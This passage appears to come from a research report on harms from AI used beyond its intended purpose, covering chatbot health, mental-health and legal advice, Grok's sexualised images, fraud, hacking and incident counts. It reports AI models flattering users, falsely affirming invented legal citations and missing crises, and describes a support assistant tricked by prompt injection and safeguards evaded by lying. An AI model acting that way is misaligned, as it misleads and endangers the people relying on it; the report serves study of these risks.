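Caution can also keep patients from hearing about a treatment. Only one drug has US approval for binge-eating disorder. When the models were asked an open question about what they would recommend, they named the drug in 92% of their answers to clinicians but 18% of their answers to patients. Patients who knew to ask specifically about medication were usually told about it.

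### Emotional support

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares represent around 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Any service with that many users would have many in crisis, and the estimates don't show whether the conversations helped, made things worse or had no effect.

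Few of these people seem to be looking for a specialised product. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) recruited Americans who used chatbots at least weekly for their mental or emotional health. Users of purpose-built therapy bots could take part, but every participant used a general chatbot.

The evidence of benefit is mostly self-reported. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that 20% of posts about therapy on Reddit's ChatGPT forum were personal stories of a positive effect, compared with 1.8% of all posts, but people who post on a fan forum are not a representative sample. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) is more informative because it reports interviews with 20 people in the UK who had mental-health conditions and experience of therapy. They valued a listener who was available immediately and didn't judge them. They found chatbots effective for mild to moderate distress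 but inadequate for crises and trauma.

Tests from 2025 support that boundary. Shah and colleagues sent six models statements that would oblige a therapist to stop and assess the danger. Clinicians then checked the replies for five basic elements, such as naming the risk and giving a specific source of help. None of the models met a satisfactory standard. ChatGPT's replies all expressed empathy, but fewer than half explicitly named the danger. Claude's replies all named it. These models are also out of date, and the test statements were blunt, while people in trouble are often less direct. Draelos and colleagues cite a test in which someone mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges, and GPT-4o's reply offered sympathy and a list of bridges.

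Chatbots can also do subtler harm through *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. Anthropic found it in 9% of its guidance conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships. Typically, Claude heard one side of a quarrel and agreed that the other person was in the wrong. It gave in more often when people argued back. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems, and the rate of sycophancy about relationships fell by half in a test built from conversations where earlier models had given in.

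It is hard to tell how much harm such conversations do. The Decoder reports on an Anthropic study of Claude conversations that could undermine a person's grip on reality or their independence. At the study's rates, about 76,000 ChatGPT conversations a day would have severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. But ChatGPT's rates may differ from Claude's, and the estimate doesn't show how many people were actually harmed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with people. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are unhappy and alone have more reason to seek out a chatbot. Families have sued over deaths that followed chatbot use, but lawsuits don't show how common such deaths are.

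Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, call the use of general chatbots for mental health support off-label because companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft state that their chatbots are not mental-health services. The term fits those disclaimers, but it fits the products themselves less well. The 21 American users the researchers interviewed misunderstood what they were using. Some believed that HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, protected what they typed as it would protect what they told a therapist, but it generally doesn't protect conversations with these chatbots.

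Kwesi and colleagues conclude that disclaimers do little to stop people, and they propose *harm reduction*, an approach from drug policy that accepts that a risky behaviour will continue and tries to make it safer. When a chatbot detected serious distress, it would say that it isn't a therapist and link to confidential help. Chatbots would also delete conversations after a short time unless the user chose otherwise, since most interviewees never changed the default settings. Outside auditors would check how companies handle the data. The proposal is sensible, but it mostly addresses privacy, the subject of the interviews, and would do less for someone who gets bad advice.

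### Legal help

The best-known failure in law is the invented citation. A reference to a court decision follows a fixed pattern of party names, a volume, a series of law reports, a page and a year. A language model trained on many of these references can write a new one in perfect form, with a convincing summary, whether or not the case exists. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, attribute this to the fact that models must produce a likely continuation even where they have little data to go on. A chatbot that searches a legal database can avoid inventing cases, but it may still misstate what a real one decided.

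In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research an airline passenger's injury claim and filed a brief that cited decisions nobody could find. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

The publicity didn't stop the practice. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It passed 500 cases in November 2025, when several new ones were arriving each day, so the total must now be well above that. Many of the cases involve people who had no lawyer.

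Chatbot errors in court filings get counted because opposing lawyers and judges have good reason to check the citations. Nobody checks what a chatbot told a tenant about a lease if the tenant simply moves out. Medical errors are even harder to trace. Draelos and colleagues point out that when a patient comes to serious harm, it is unlikely that anyone will search that patient's chatbot history. The hundreds of court cases are therefore weak evidence on whether chatbots are worse at law than at medicine.

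### Why people can't tell a good answer from a bad one

Bertina and Shakeri use an idea from economics to explain why people trust this kind of advice. Advice is a *credence good*, meaning buyers can't judge its quality even after getting it, so they rely on signs they can judge, such as fluent language and a confident tone. In human advisers those signs are at least loosely related to training, but a chatbot writes just as fluently when it is wrong. In one experiment that Bertina and Shakeri describe, readers compared ChatGPT's replies to 50 personal dilemmas with those of newspaper advice columnists, and rated ChatGPT's as more balanced, empathetic and helpful. The readers still said they would rather consult a human about their own problems.

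Chatbot users also usually have no equivalent of a prescriber, so the same untrained person asks the question, judges the answer and acts on it. Involving a trained professional helps only if that person checks the answer, as the lawyer in *Mata* could have done.

The product also doesn't show where its tested range ends. Users type questions about a recipe and a child's fever into the same box and get answers in the same tone. A usage policy may forbid tailored medical advice, but it isn't on the screen. Only 11% of the answers that Flathers and colleagues collected included a statement that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice, and 21 of the 41 models included one less than 2% of the time. Advice to see a professional is far more common, but perhaps too common to be useful. If 95% of answers recommend a doctor, the recommendation can't help users tell urgent problems from trivial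 ones.

### Compared with no help at all

All of this compares chatbots with professionals, but defenders of chatbots reply that many people have no professional to turn to. According to Kwesi and colleagues, about 60% of US mental-health professionals have no room for new patients, and more than 122 million Americans live in areas with a shortage of these professionals. *The Typing Cure* (2024), based on interviews with 21 people in several countries, describes users in severe distress with nowhere else to go. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they were using it because they couldn't get or afford a professional. For them, a chatbot that is right most of the time could be a great improvement.

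The argument is a good one for the people it describes, but it's unclear how many ChatGPT users that includes. OpenAI stresses that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. But 15 of the day's 24 hours fall outside that window, although people sleep through about half of them. OpenAI also highlights "hospital deserts", places more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital. Even in Wyoming, the state with the highest share, only about 4% of health messages came from such places. Someone who lives next door to a hospital may still be unable to pay for care, but most users probably have some alternative.

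The alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine. Bean and colleagues compared the two and found that chatbots did no better, though newer models might. For emotional support, the alternative may be a friend or nothing, and the studies above don't include a group that went without a chatbot.

The comparison also changes if the chatbot affects whether someone seeks help. In the KFF poll, 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. These people can still see a professional, and false reassurance can be worse for them than no answer. Anecdotes show both harm and benefit. Draelos and colleagues mention an elderly man whom ChatGPT wrongly reassured during a minor stroke, which delayed his care. OpenAI describes a woman in Indonesia who suddenly lost vision. Her family blamed tiredness, but ChatGPT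 warned of a possible stroke, and she went to hospital and largely recovered.

The case for using chatbots is therefore strongest when someone has mild distress or a simple question and no affordable alternative, and weakest in an emergency, when the alternative is usually an ambulance or a crisis line. If that is right, the most important ability for a chatbot to have is recognising an emergency.

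### When the provider adopts the use

OpenAI now treats health as an intended use of ChatGPT. In January 2026 it announced a dedicated health section (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, OpenAI, 2026). The new features "formalize how many people already use the chatbot", according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). In July the company opened the feature to US users, who can connect their medical records and Apple Health data (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI, 2026). By then more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

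Under the EU's definition, this kind of promotion makes understanding one's health part of the system's intended purpose. Anthropic's position is more awkward because it states that Claude "is not designed to provide medical guidance or professional care", yet it studies how people use Claude for guidance, trains new models to give better guidance and plans tests for high-stakes areas such as health and law. This is probably better for users than ignoring such use, but it makes the disclaimer less convincing.

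When a provider adopts a use, it has a reason to test it, and outsiders have a named product to examine. The first results were poor. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that *CARE-Bench* cites, ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of written cases that were clear emergencies, and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. OpenAI's June update promised improvement on this point, so the current rates may be lower. But a tool that misses half of emergencies fails at the task that matters most in judging whether it is better than no help.

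How much testing an adopted use requires is now in dispute. OpenAI wants the FDA to clarify its rules for consumer medical AI, and argues that demanding evidence on every potential disease would be "neither feasible nor necessary". OpenAI is surely right that nobody can run a trial for every question a person might type, but a much smaller trial could test whether ordinary people using the product recognise the emergencies they most need to catch. Bean and colleagues have already shown how to run one.

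## How are AI systems turned to deliberate harm, and how often?

Some people use AI systems to humiliate, cheat or rob someone. They often need no technical skill, because the harm comes from one of the product's ordinary functions. Social media companies, for example, sometimes remove a post automatically once enough users have reported it. Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025) describes how trolls on TikTok exploited this by using the report button, which every user has, on posts from creators from minority groups.

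People can misuse narrow systems (researchers once used a drug-discovery model to generate toxic molecules), but general-purpose systems are easier to misuse because they do so many things well. They are also hard to restrict. A fraudulent email can look just like an honest one, and the model has no access to the sender's intent, so a safeguard that blocks fraudulent emails will probably block some honest ones. Hoffmann expects the same trade-off with computer code.

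### Sexualised images of real people

The best-documented recent case involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok's account to alter it, and the result appears in the same public thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that a single reply on X could make and spread a fake sexual image, which used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a picture of the target, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere.

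X gained the editing tools in December 2025. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs, or to put them in sexual poses.

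Estimates of how many images were sexualised depend on what counts:

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Images of anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing or coated in suggestive fluid | 65% of images, or 3 million |
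| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok made one | About 3% of conversations that produced an image |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group that Musk has sued over its earlier research on X, took a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, and that 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaled up to all the images, that makes about 23,000 images of children. Because the estimate is based on only 101 examples, chance alone could make it too high or too low by about a fifth.

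Neither January estimate measures consent. The Center's definition includes swimwear, so it would cover Musk's picture of himself. But many of the people depicted clearly hadn't agreed. One woman replied to an altered picture of herself by saying she had given no permission and demanding that Grok delete it.

On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users. A week later it said that Grok's account would no longer make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The fall from 65% to 3% may overstate the effect of these restrictions, because the two figures measure different things. The lower figure leaves out sexualised images that nobody had explicitly requested, images of invented people, and 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available. People may have been more likely to delete the worst ones. The restrictions probably did help, since Conger and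 colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis, although it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't initially cover Grok's own app and website. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a new investigation that had found explicit material still on the platform.

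Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases from 839 users. Nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases, and the 170 with more than one case accounted for 56%. About 81% of the people depicted looked female. An AI model classified nearly a quarter of the targets as private individuals, but it was right about targets' public roles only about half the time, so that share is very uncertain.

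The requests were often mundane. Users asked Grok to open two buttons on a shirt, shorten a hem, change a fabric or turn the person around. A clothes shop might ask for any of these edits to a picture of its own fashion model. The requests are abusive because of whose photograph is edited and the combined effect of the edits, so a filter that looks for forbidden words would miss many of them.

Requests like these don't fit Musk's suggestion that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might be the cause when Grok did something unexpected. xAI also had plenty of warning. Researchers had already studied 20 websites and 29 apps for "nudifying" photographs. The EU has since banned such apps. In August 2025, 15 American consumer and child-protection groups wrote to regulators about Grok's new "spicy" mode, which could produce nude videos. The mode did not yet work on photographs that users uploaded,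 but the letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), warned that xAI could lift this limit at any moment and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that safety staff at X also repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. From spring 2025 onwards, one person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. For most of that year, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people. Some of these sources are anonymous, and xAI didn't respond to the reporters' questions, but the August letter is public and its prediction was accurate.

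This looks much more like a decision to accept the risk of a use than a failure to foresee it. Musk was pushing for people to spend more time with Grok, and daily downloads of the app were 72% higher in the first weeks of January than in the same part of December. Thirty-five US attorneys general alleged that xAI's product choices and marketing contributed to the abuse, according to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*. Users who undressed strangers in images were still misusing Grok, since X's stated policy forbids non-consensual nudity. But a provider that advertises a "spicy" mode moves its product's intended purpose some way towards that abuse.

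### Fraud and impersonation

In most fraud involving AI, the swindler uses a system to produce something convincing, such as a message, voice or face. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. Attackers can also deceive the AI system itself, as in April 2026, when hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking the AI support assistant of Meta, Instagram's owner. The victims included ordinary users, the retailer Sephora and the old account of the Obama White House. The hackers posted pro-Iranian messages on some accounts and offered others for sale.

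Meta had introduced the assistant partly to help people recover their accounts. The hackers persuaded it, in ordinary written messages, to recover accounts that weren't theirs. Allmendinger and colleagues class this as a security vulnerability, but it is also impersonation, and a human support agent could fall for the same trick.

Meta had foreseen the general danger. In its annual report to investors of 29 January, it warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". (*Prompt injection* means feeding a model text that makes it act against its instructions.) It also warned that outsiders might trick "employees, contractors, vendors, or users" into disclosing information. In its next report, 13 days after the takeovers began, Meta added AI agents to that list. It also said that its AI work had introduced new vulnerabilities, where it had previously said only that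 the work "may introduce" them. It didn't mention that anyone had tricked the assistant. These changes don't show that Meta knew about this particular weakness, but a company that automates account recovery should expect thieves to target it.

### Help with hacking

Evidence on hacking comes largely from AI companies' own threat reports, which describe abuse the companies have detected and stopped. Hoffmann cites an early example from 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing and other deception. At that stage, hackers were mostly using the chatbot to help them write.

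By late 2025 the AI was doing much more of the work. In August Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to extort money from them. In November it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the same tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80% to 90% of that campaign. The hackers got past the model's safeguards partly by lying about what the work was for. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

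Searching a network for weaknesses is an ordinary task for a coding tool, because defenders need to find weaknesses to fix them. Anthropic knew that hackers might use Claude this way, since it forbids such use and had published the extortion case only weeks before it detected the second campaign. Foreseeing the misuse did not prevent it, but it probably helped the company recognise it.

AI companies' threat reports are valuable because nobody else can see the conversations, but for the same reason outsiders can't check them. A company reports only the abuse it caught and chose to disclose. It can't count what it missed, or what hackers did with models they run on their own computers. It also has some interest in appearing vigilant, and perhaps in showing how capable its models are. The reports are therefore good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but not of how common it is.

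### What incident databases count

Most attempts to count AI harms across companies start from public databases of incidents, which rely on news reports. One is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that began in 2020. Its editors collect and index reports of harms and near misses, and by October 2025 it listed more than 1,200 incidents. The AIAAIC Repository works in a similar way. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that groups news reports about the same event.

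The number of entries in the monitor is a poor guide to how many people suffered harm or how badly, because an incident can be any size. The whole Grok episode, with about three million images, is one entry (OECD, *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images*, 2026), and so is an episode in which a chatbot insults one student.

Events that no journalist reports usually don't appear in the databases, and large companies in English-speaking countries get the most coverage. Hoffmann adds that journalists prefer striking stories, so the databases probably overrepresent deliberate misuse relative to duller harms, such as software that gives shop workers unpredictable shifts. But people who misuse AI also try to hide it, which creates a bias in the other direction. Someone may never learn that a fake nude of them exists, or that the voice on the telephone was synthetic. It isn't clear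 which bias is larger.

The databases also lack a denominator, because no incident database records the uses that caused no harm. Fontana and colleagues sampled harmless conversations too, so they could report that 3% of conversations went wrong.

### Six ways that AI causes harm

Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. After studying more than 200 incidents closely, Hoffmann identified six "mechanisms" that lead from the use of an AI system to harm. The first three involve someone who intends harm:

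| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | An app undresses people in photographs |
| Misuse | Someone uses a system to do harm, against the developer's intentions | Forum users make cloned celebrity voices say hateful things |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker makes the system behave wrongly | Hackers trick a support assistant into giving them accounts |
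| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or shows bias | An algorithm in Arkansas miscalculates disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failure of human oversight | People who should correct the system don't | Reviewers reject more than half of the English tests that voice software flagged, although it had flagged 97% of all tests |
| Integration harm | A working system damages the setting around it | A gunfire detector in Chicago doubles police dispatches and slows the response to emergency calls |

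Hoffmann then applied the scheme to a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. In another 48, someone intended harm, but it was impossible to tell whether the case was harm by design or misuse. A fake nude, for example, usually doesn't show whether it was made with an undressing app or a general image editor. The distinction matters because a government can ban an app that exists for abuse but is unlikely to ban every image editor.

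The scheme has no category for off-label use. If a tool makes errors in a job it wasn't built for, the incident will probably be classed as an AI failure. If the tool works but disrupts the job, the incident will probably be classed as integration harm. Hoffmann lists COMPAS as an AI failure because of its reported racial bias, although judges were also using it for a purpose it wasn't designed for. The wrongful arrests after face searches are also listed as AI failures, although in most of them the police treated a lead as an identification, which seems more like a failure of human oversight. The 89 AI failures may therefore include many cases of off-label use that nobody has counted separately.

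### Coding 9,001 incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues have come closest to counting uses outside the intended purpose. They combined the three databases and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. More than two-thirds came only from the OECD's monitor. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified each incident by applying written rules to its records and news articles. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's.

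One rule asks the model to state in a clause what the provider presents the system as being for. It must then give the incident one of three labels:

- *Within purpose* means that someone used the system for what it is evidently for, even if errors, bias or bad design then caused harm.
- *Misuse* means that someone used it in a way that didn't accord with that purpose. This is broader than Hoffmann's term because it doesn't require bad intentions, so it includes off-label use.
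- *Unclear* applies only when the material doesn't show how the system was used.

For misuse, the model also records whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible. It doesn't record whether the misuse was foreseeable, which the researchers regard as a legal question.

Totals for these labels could show how often harm comes from unintended use, but the paper gives none. The nearest figure it reports is that 43% of all the incidents fall under "malicious actors and misuse", one of seven broad categories of risk. This category covers fraud, fake intimate images, cyberattacks, weapons, political deepfakes and mass surveillance. It therefore includes systems that did exactly what their makers intended, such as undressing apps, and leaves out the employer who innocently puts a gate system to another use.

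The 43% figure is hard to reconcile with Hoffmann's sample, in which most incidents were unintentional. The two studies use different databases, years and category definitions, so neither refutes the other. Deliberate harm is clearly a large part of what journalists report about AI, but its share of all the harm AI does is unknown.

### What companies told their investors

Allmendinger and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether companies had publicly acknowledged a type of risk before it caused harm. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must describe in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers took the 1,901 incidents for which they had a company's filings from before and after the event, and sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk. They counted a risk as never disclosed if neither the filings in force before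 the incident nor the next one mentioned that type of risk.

By that measure, companies never disclosed the risk behind 42% of incidents of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, a category that also includes fake intimate images of individuals. In most of these cases, a user or a third party had misused the company's system. The researchers suggest companies stay silent because the victims bear the loss, and because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post.

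Overreliance and unsafe use is the risk type closest to unintended harm, and more than half of its incidents involved a risk that the company never disclosed. Tesla warned investors about drivers relying too much on its driver-assistance features, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly said nothing comparable about their chatbots. But across the group of five risk types that includes overreliance, the share of incidents involving a risk the company never disclosed fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since then.

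The fraud figure is uncertain because it rests on fewer than 100 incidents. Almost half of the incidents in the "malicious actors and misuse" category have no named company, and many others involve private companies, which don't have to file. X is private, so the comparison excludes the Grok episode.

A company may also have foreseen a harm that it left out of its filings. The rules cover what matters to investors, so a company as large as Alphabet may know about a risk and reasonably judge it too small to mention. Disclosing a risk is only weak evidence that a company foresaw the harm. When the researchers checked a sample of incidents whose risk type had been disclosed both before and after, almost half of the matching passages were general remarks about the company's AI. In January 2024, for example, Alphabet warned that "unintended consequences, uses, or customization" of its AI tools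 might affect human rights, privacy or jobs. That warning applies to nearly any AI system and would not help a designer work out which unintended uses to expect.

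## Why do designers fail to foresee how their systems will be used?

A warning as vague as Alphabet's may mean that a company has little idea how people will use its products, or that it has a good idea and would rather not go into detail. Researchers have offered four main explanations for why designers might really not know: they picture users who resemble themselves, no design can determine how people will use it, designers don't imagine harm well, and they think anticipating it is someone else's job. Critics reply that the makers often knew how their products would be used.

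### Designers who design for themselves

Designers need a picture of their users before the system has any. They can build one from surveys and tests, or they can rely on their own habits and tastes. The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich called the second approach the *I-methodology*. Designers who use it assume, often without noticing, that users are like them.

The Digital City, an online service that opened in Amsterdam in January 1994, is a well-documented example. A hackers' group and a cultural centre founded it, working with the city government. They wanted to bring the general public onto the Internet, including people who knew nothing about computers, so they gave members free access and arranged the menus like a town, with a "post office" for email. A survey soon showed that only 9% of members were women.

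*Gendered User-Representations* (Rommes, 2000) describes how the designers replaced the text menus with a graphical interface within a year. The team was busy fixing technical faults and carried out hardly any of the members' suggestions unless the members did the programming themselves. Four members joined the team, all male hackers, making it six men and one woman. The new interface needed a colour monitor and a fast modem, but the women on the service tended to have older equipment. Members now had to switch to another program to talk to each other, and women talked to other members more than men did. The designers kept a text version for older computers but described moving around it as "annoying".

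This account of the redesign is convincing, but it can't explain the 9%, which came from the first version. A more balanced team had designed that version, and women found it easier to use than men did. Rommes gives no count of women after the redesign. The designers also had the survey, so they knew roughly who was and wasn't using the service. They were short of time, and the project's funders encouraged experimentation more than ease of use.

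In 2004 Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra compared the Digital City with a private-sector network. They found that designers imagined how they themselves would use the technology and assumed everyone else would do the same, according to the summary in Fischer, Östlund and Peine (2020), *Of robots and humans*. Aiming a product at "everybody" probably encourages this, because the team has no particular group of users to ask, as it would if it were designing for night nurses. Designers of general-purpose chatbots face the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

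These case studies are about people whom a design put off or shut out, whereas off-label use and misuse involve people who can use the system but do something with it that its designers didn't intend. Designers who rely on the I-methodology plausibly overlook such users too, though neither case study tests this. For example, a designer who would never search for an ex-partner's face may not think of a photo-search tool as useful to stalkers.

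Fischer and colleagues, however, found that engineers at two robot laboratories pictured users as outsiders with little technical ability, and didn't usually take themselves as the model. The engineers relied on specialists such as therapists to tell them what those users wanted. Fischer made 19 visits over six months to the laboratories, both at a European university. One was developing a talking robot head for older people, and the other worked on robots more generally.

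The engineers' other ideas about users came from the technology they were building. After improving a robot's memory for where objects were, some thought it might help people with dementia. Another had written a learning algorithm for an electricity company and assumed that a waste-treatment plant could use it unchanged. When someone joked about a robot that unrolls toilet paper, a colleague objected that it would have no user and was told, "Well, elderly care." In a laboratory once furnished as a living room, engineers were clearing out the household objects to make space for equipment. One of them explained, "This place is about technology, not about the use."

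People who start from what a machine can do and then look for someone who would appreciate it are more likely to think of beneficiaries than of someone who would use it against another person or for a job it does badly. The study covers only two laboratories, both working on prototypes, so it can't show which real uses the engineers missed. But if engineers imagine users this way because of their daily work, hiring different engineers to do the same work may help less than hoped.

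### What a design can't settle

Even a designer who understands the first users accurately can't be sure what they, or later users, will do. In *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, Ihde (2008) uses the term *designer fallacy* for the belief that a technology's use follows from its designer's intentions. He modelled the term on the "intentional fallacy", literary critics' name for the mistake of thinking that a text means whatever its author meant by it.

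Ihde, a philosopher of technology, argues that a technology can have several stable uses, and calls this *multistability*. A screwdriver can tighten screws, hold down a tent or injure someone. Ihde compares this to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box. Viewers can see it as a cube from either of two angles or, with some effort, as an ant-like animal, and none of these is the correct way to see it.

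*Ethics and technology design* (Albrechtslund, 2007) applies the idea to designers who were trying hard to be ethical. Researchers at the University of Washington had developed a method for considering human values throughout a technology's design. In one project, they covered an office window with a large screen showing the same view live from a camera outside. They wanted to know whether a screen could give people in windowless offices some of the benefits of a view. It did, though the real window was better. But the office workers and the people walking past the camera worried about privacy.

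Few people object to ordinary windows, though these also let people watch passers-by. Albrechtslund argues that the screen can be more than a window, because someone can store the camera's pictures, enlarge them and pass them on. The Washington researchers studied these worries themselves, so the case shows that a careful method doesn't confine a product to the use its designers had in mind, even when they notice the problem.

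Albrechtslund concludes that designers can anticipate uses but not predict them. They can imagine a range of possible uses and prepare for them, while accepting that the list is incomplete, but they can't know which uses will occur. Albrechtslund doesn't blame Alexander Graham Bell for failing to foresee teenagers' text messages. But anyone who knows that a camera feed can be recorded can foresee that somebody may record it, and the designers could remove the recording and zoom functions.

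The designer fallacy seems to excuse only some failures of foresight. Nobody can list every use of a system, but the likely ones are often close to the original. Courts moved a risk score from supervising offenders to sentencing them. Hospitals that had an alarm for deteriorating patients used it on whichever patients they admitted. Epic could not have known in 2016 that a new coronavirus was coming, but it could easily have expected hospitals to keep using the alarm when their patients changed.

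Timing makes it harder to foresee how a system will be used. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, wrote in 1982 that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Boyarskaya and colleagues), a problem now called *Collingridge's dilemma*. By the time the need is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Ihde (1999), in *Technology and prognostic predicaments*, describes a similar problem for philosophers of technology. They usually arrive after the effects are known, and those who join a project at the research stage find forecasting even harder.

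The dilemma is milder for some AI systems than for roads or power stations. A provider that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for every user at once, as X did when it restricted Grok's images in January 2026. By then Grok had produced millions of sexualised pictures, so even an easy change can come too late for the people harmed. And a company can't change the copies of a model that others have downloaded.

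### Failures of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke distinguished two ways forecasts go wrong. One is a failure of nerve, when people can't believe something new is possible, and the other is a failure of imagination, when their picture of the future isn't detailed enough to include what actually happens. Boyarskaya and colleagues think AI researchers rarely lack nerve these days, since they regard almost any problem as one AI might solve, but often fail to imagine the harm it could do.

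In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began to require authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, including "potential nefarious uses". Boyarskaya and colleagues read these statements in 35 papers that were already available online. Some authors mentioned harm only in connection with war, governments or mass disaster. Others counted benefits to companies as benefits in general, or suggested that theoretical work was exempt. One group wrote that a failure of their method might confuse researchers or engineers but "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences".

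Several authors attributed bad intentions only to users. One paper said that whether the work did good or harm "really depends on the motivation of the users". This is partly true, but it leaves the designer with nothing to do. It also ignores people who mean no harm but use a system for something it wasn't tested for. A designer who looks only for malicious users, such as stalkers, will miss the employer who uses a gate-entry system to record who came in late.

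Other authors did better by admitting uncertainty, naming tasks where their method could fail, or considering the workers who might lose income from it. Boyarskaya and colleagues don't say how many papers followed each pattern, and the link they draw between poor imagination and missed harms is a conjecture. The statements are also an imperfect guide to what the authors could imagine. The conference required them, and authors who want a paper accepted have little reason to dwell on how someone might abuse their work.

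Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 it was asked to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons about how someone might misuse such software, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, told WRAL TechWire that for someone running a small drug company, misuse was "the last thing on my mind".

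The company's software proposes new molecules for use as medicines. The researchers had spent years teaching their models to recognise toxic molecules so that they could avoid them. Ekins and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, could not at first say how anyone could do harm with this. But "within five minutes of our conversation", Urbina told Chemistry World, they realised that someone could also use the software to find poisons.

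They tried it on their own system. Overnight, it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including some known chemical weapons. The result made both of them uncomfortable, and they wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. They decided not to refine the list and never made or tested any of the molecules. They presented the experiment at the conference, published it as a warning in 2022 with two co-authors, and briefed the White House's science office.

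*Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022) quotes the published warning at length. The researchers call themselves "naive". They had been vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and dangerous chemicals, but they worked on computers and assumed those concerns were for other people. Even their own projects on Ebola and neurotoxins "had not set our alarm bells ringing". People's accounts of their own past ignorance deserve some suspicion, but this one is unflattering, and their company had not been accused of anything.

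A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, not that the new molecules were actually toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar quoted by Scientific American, says past weapons programmes repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory didn't work in practice.

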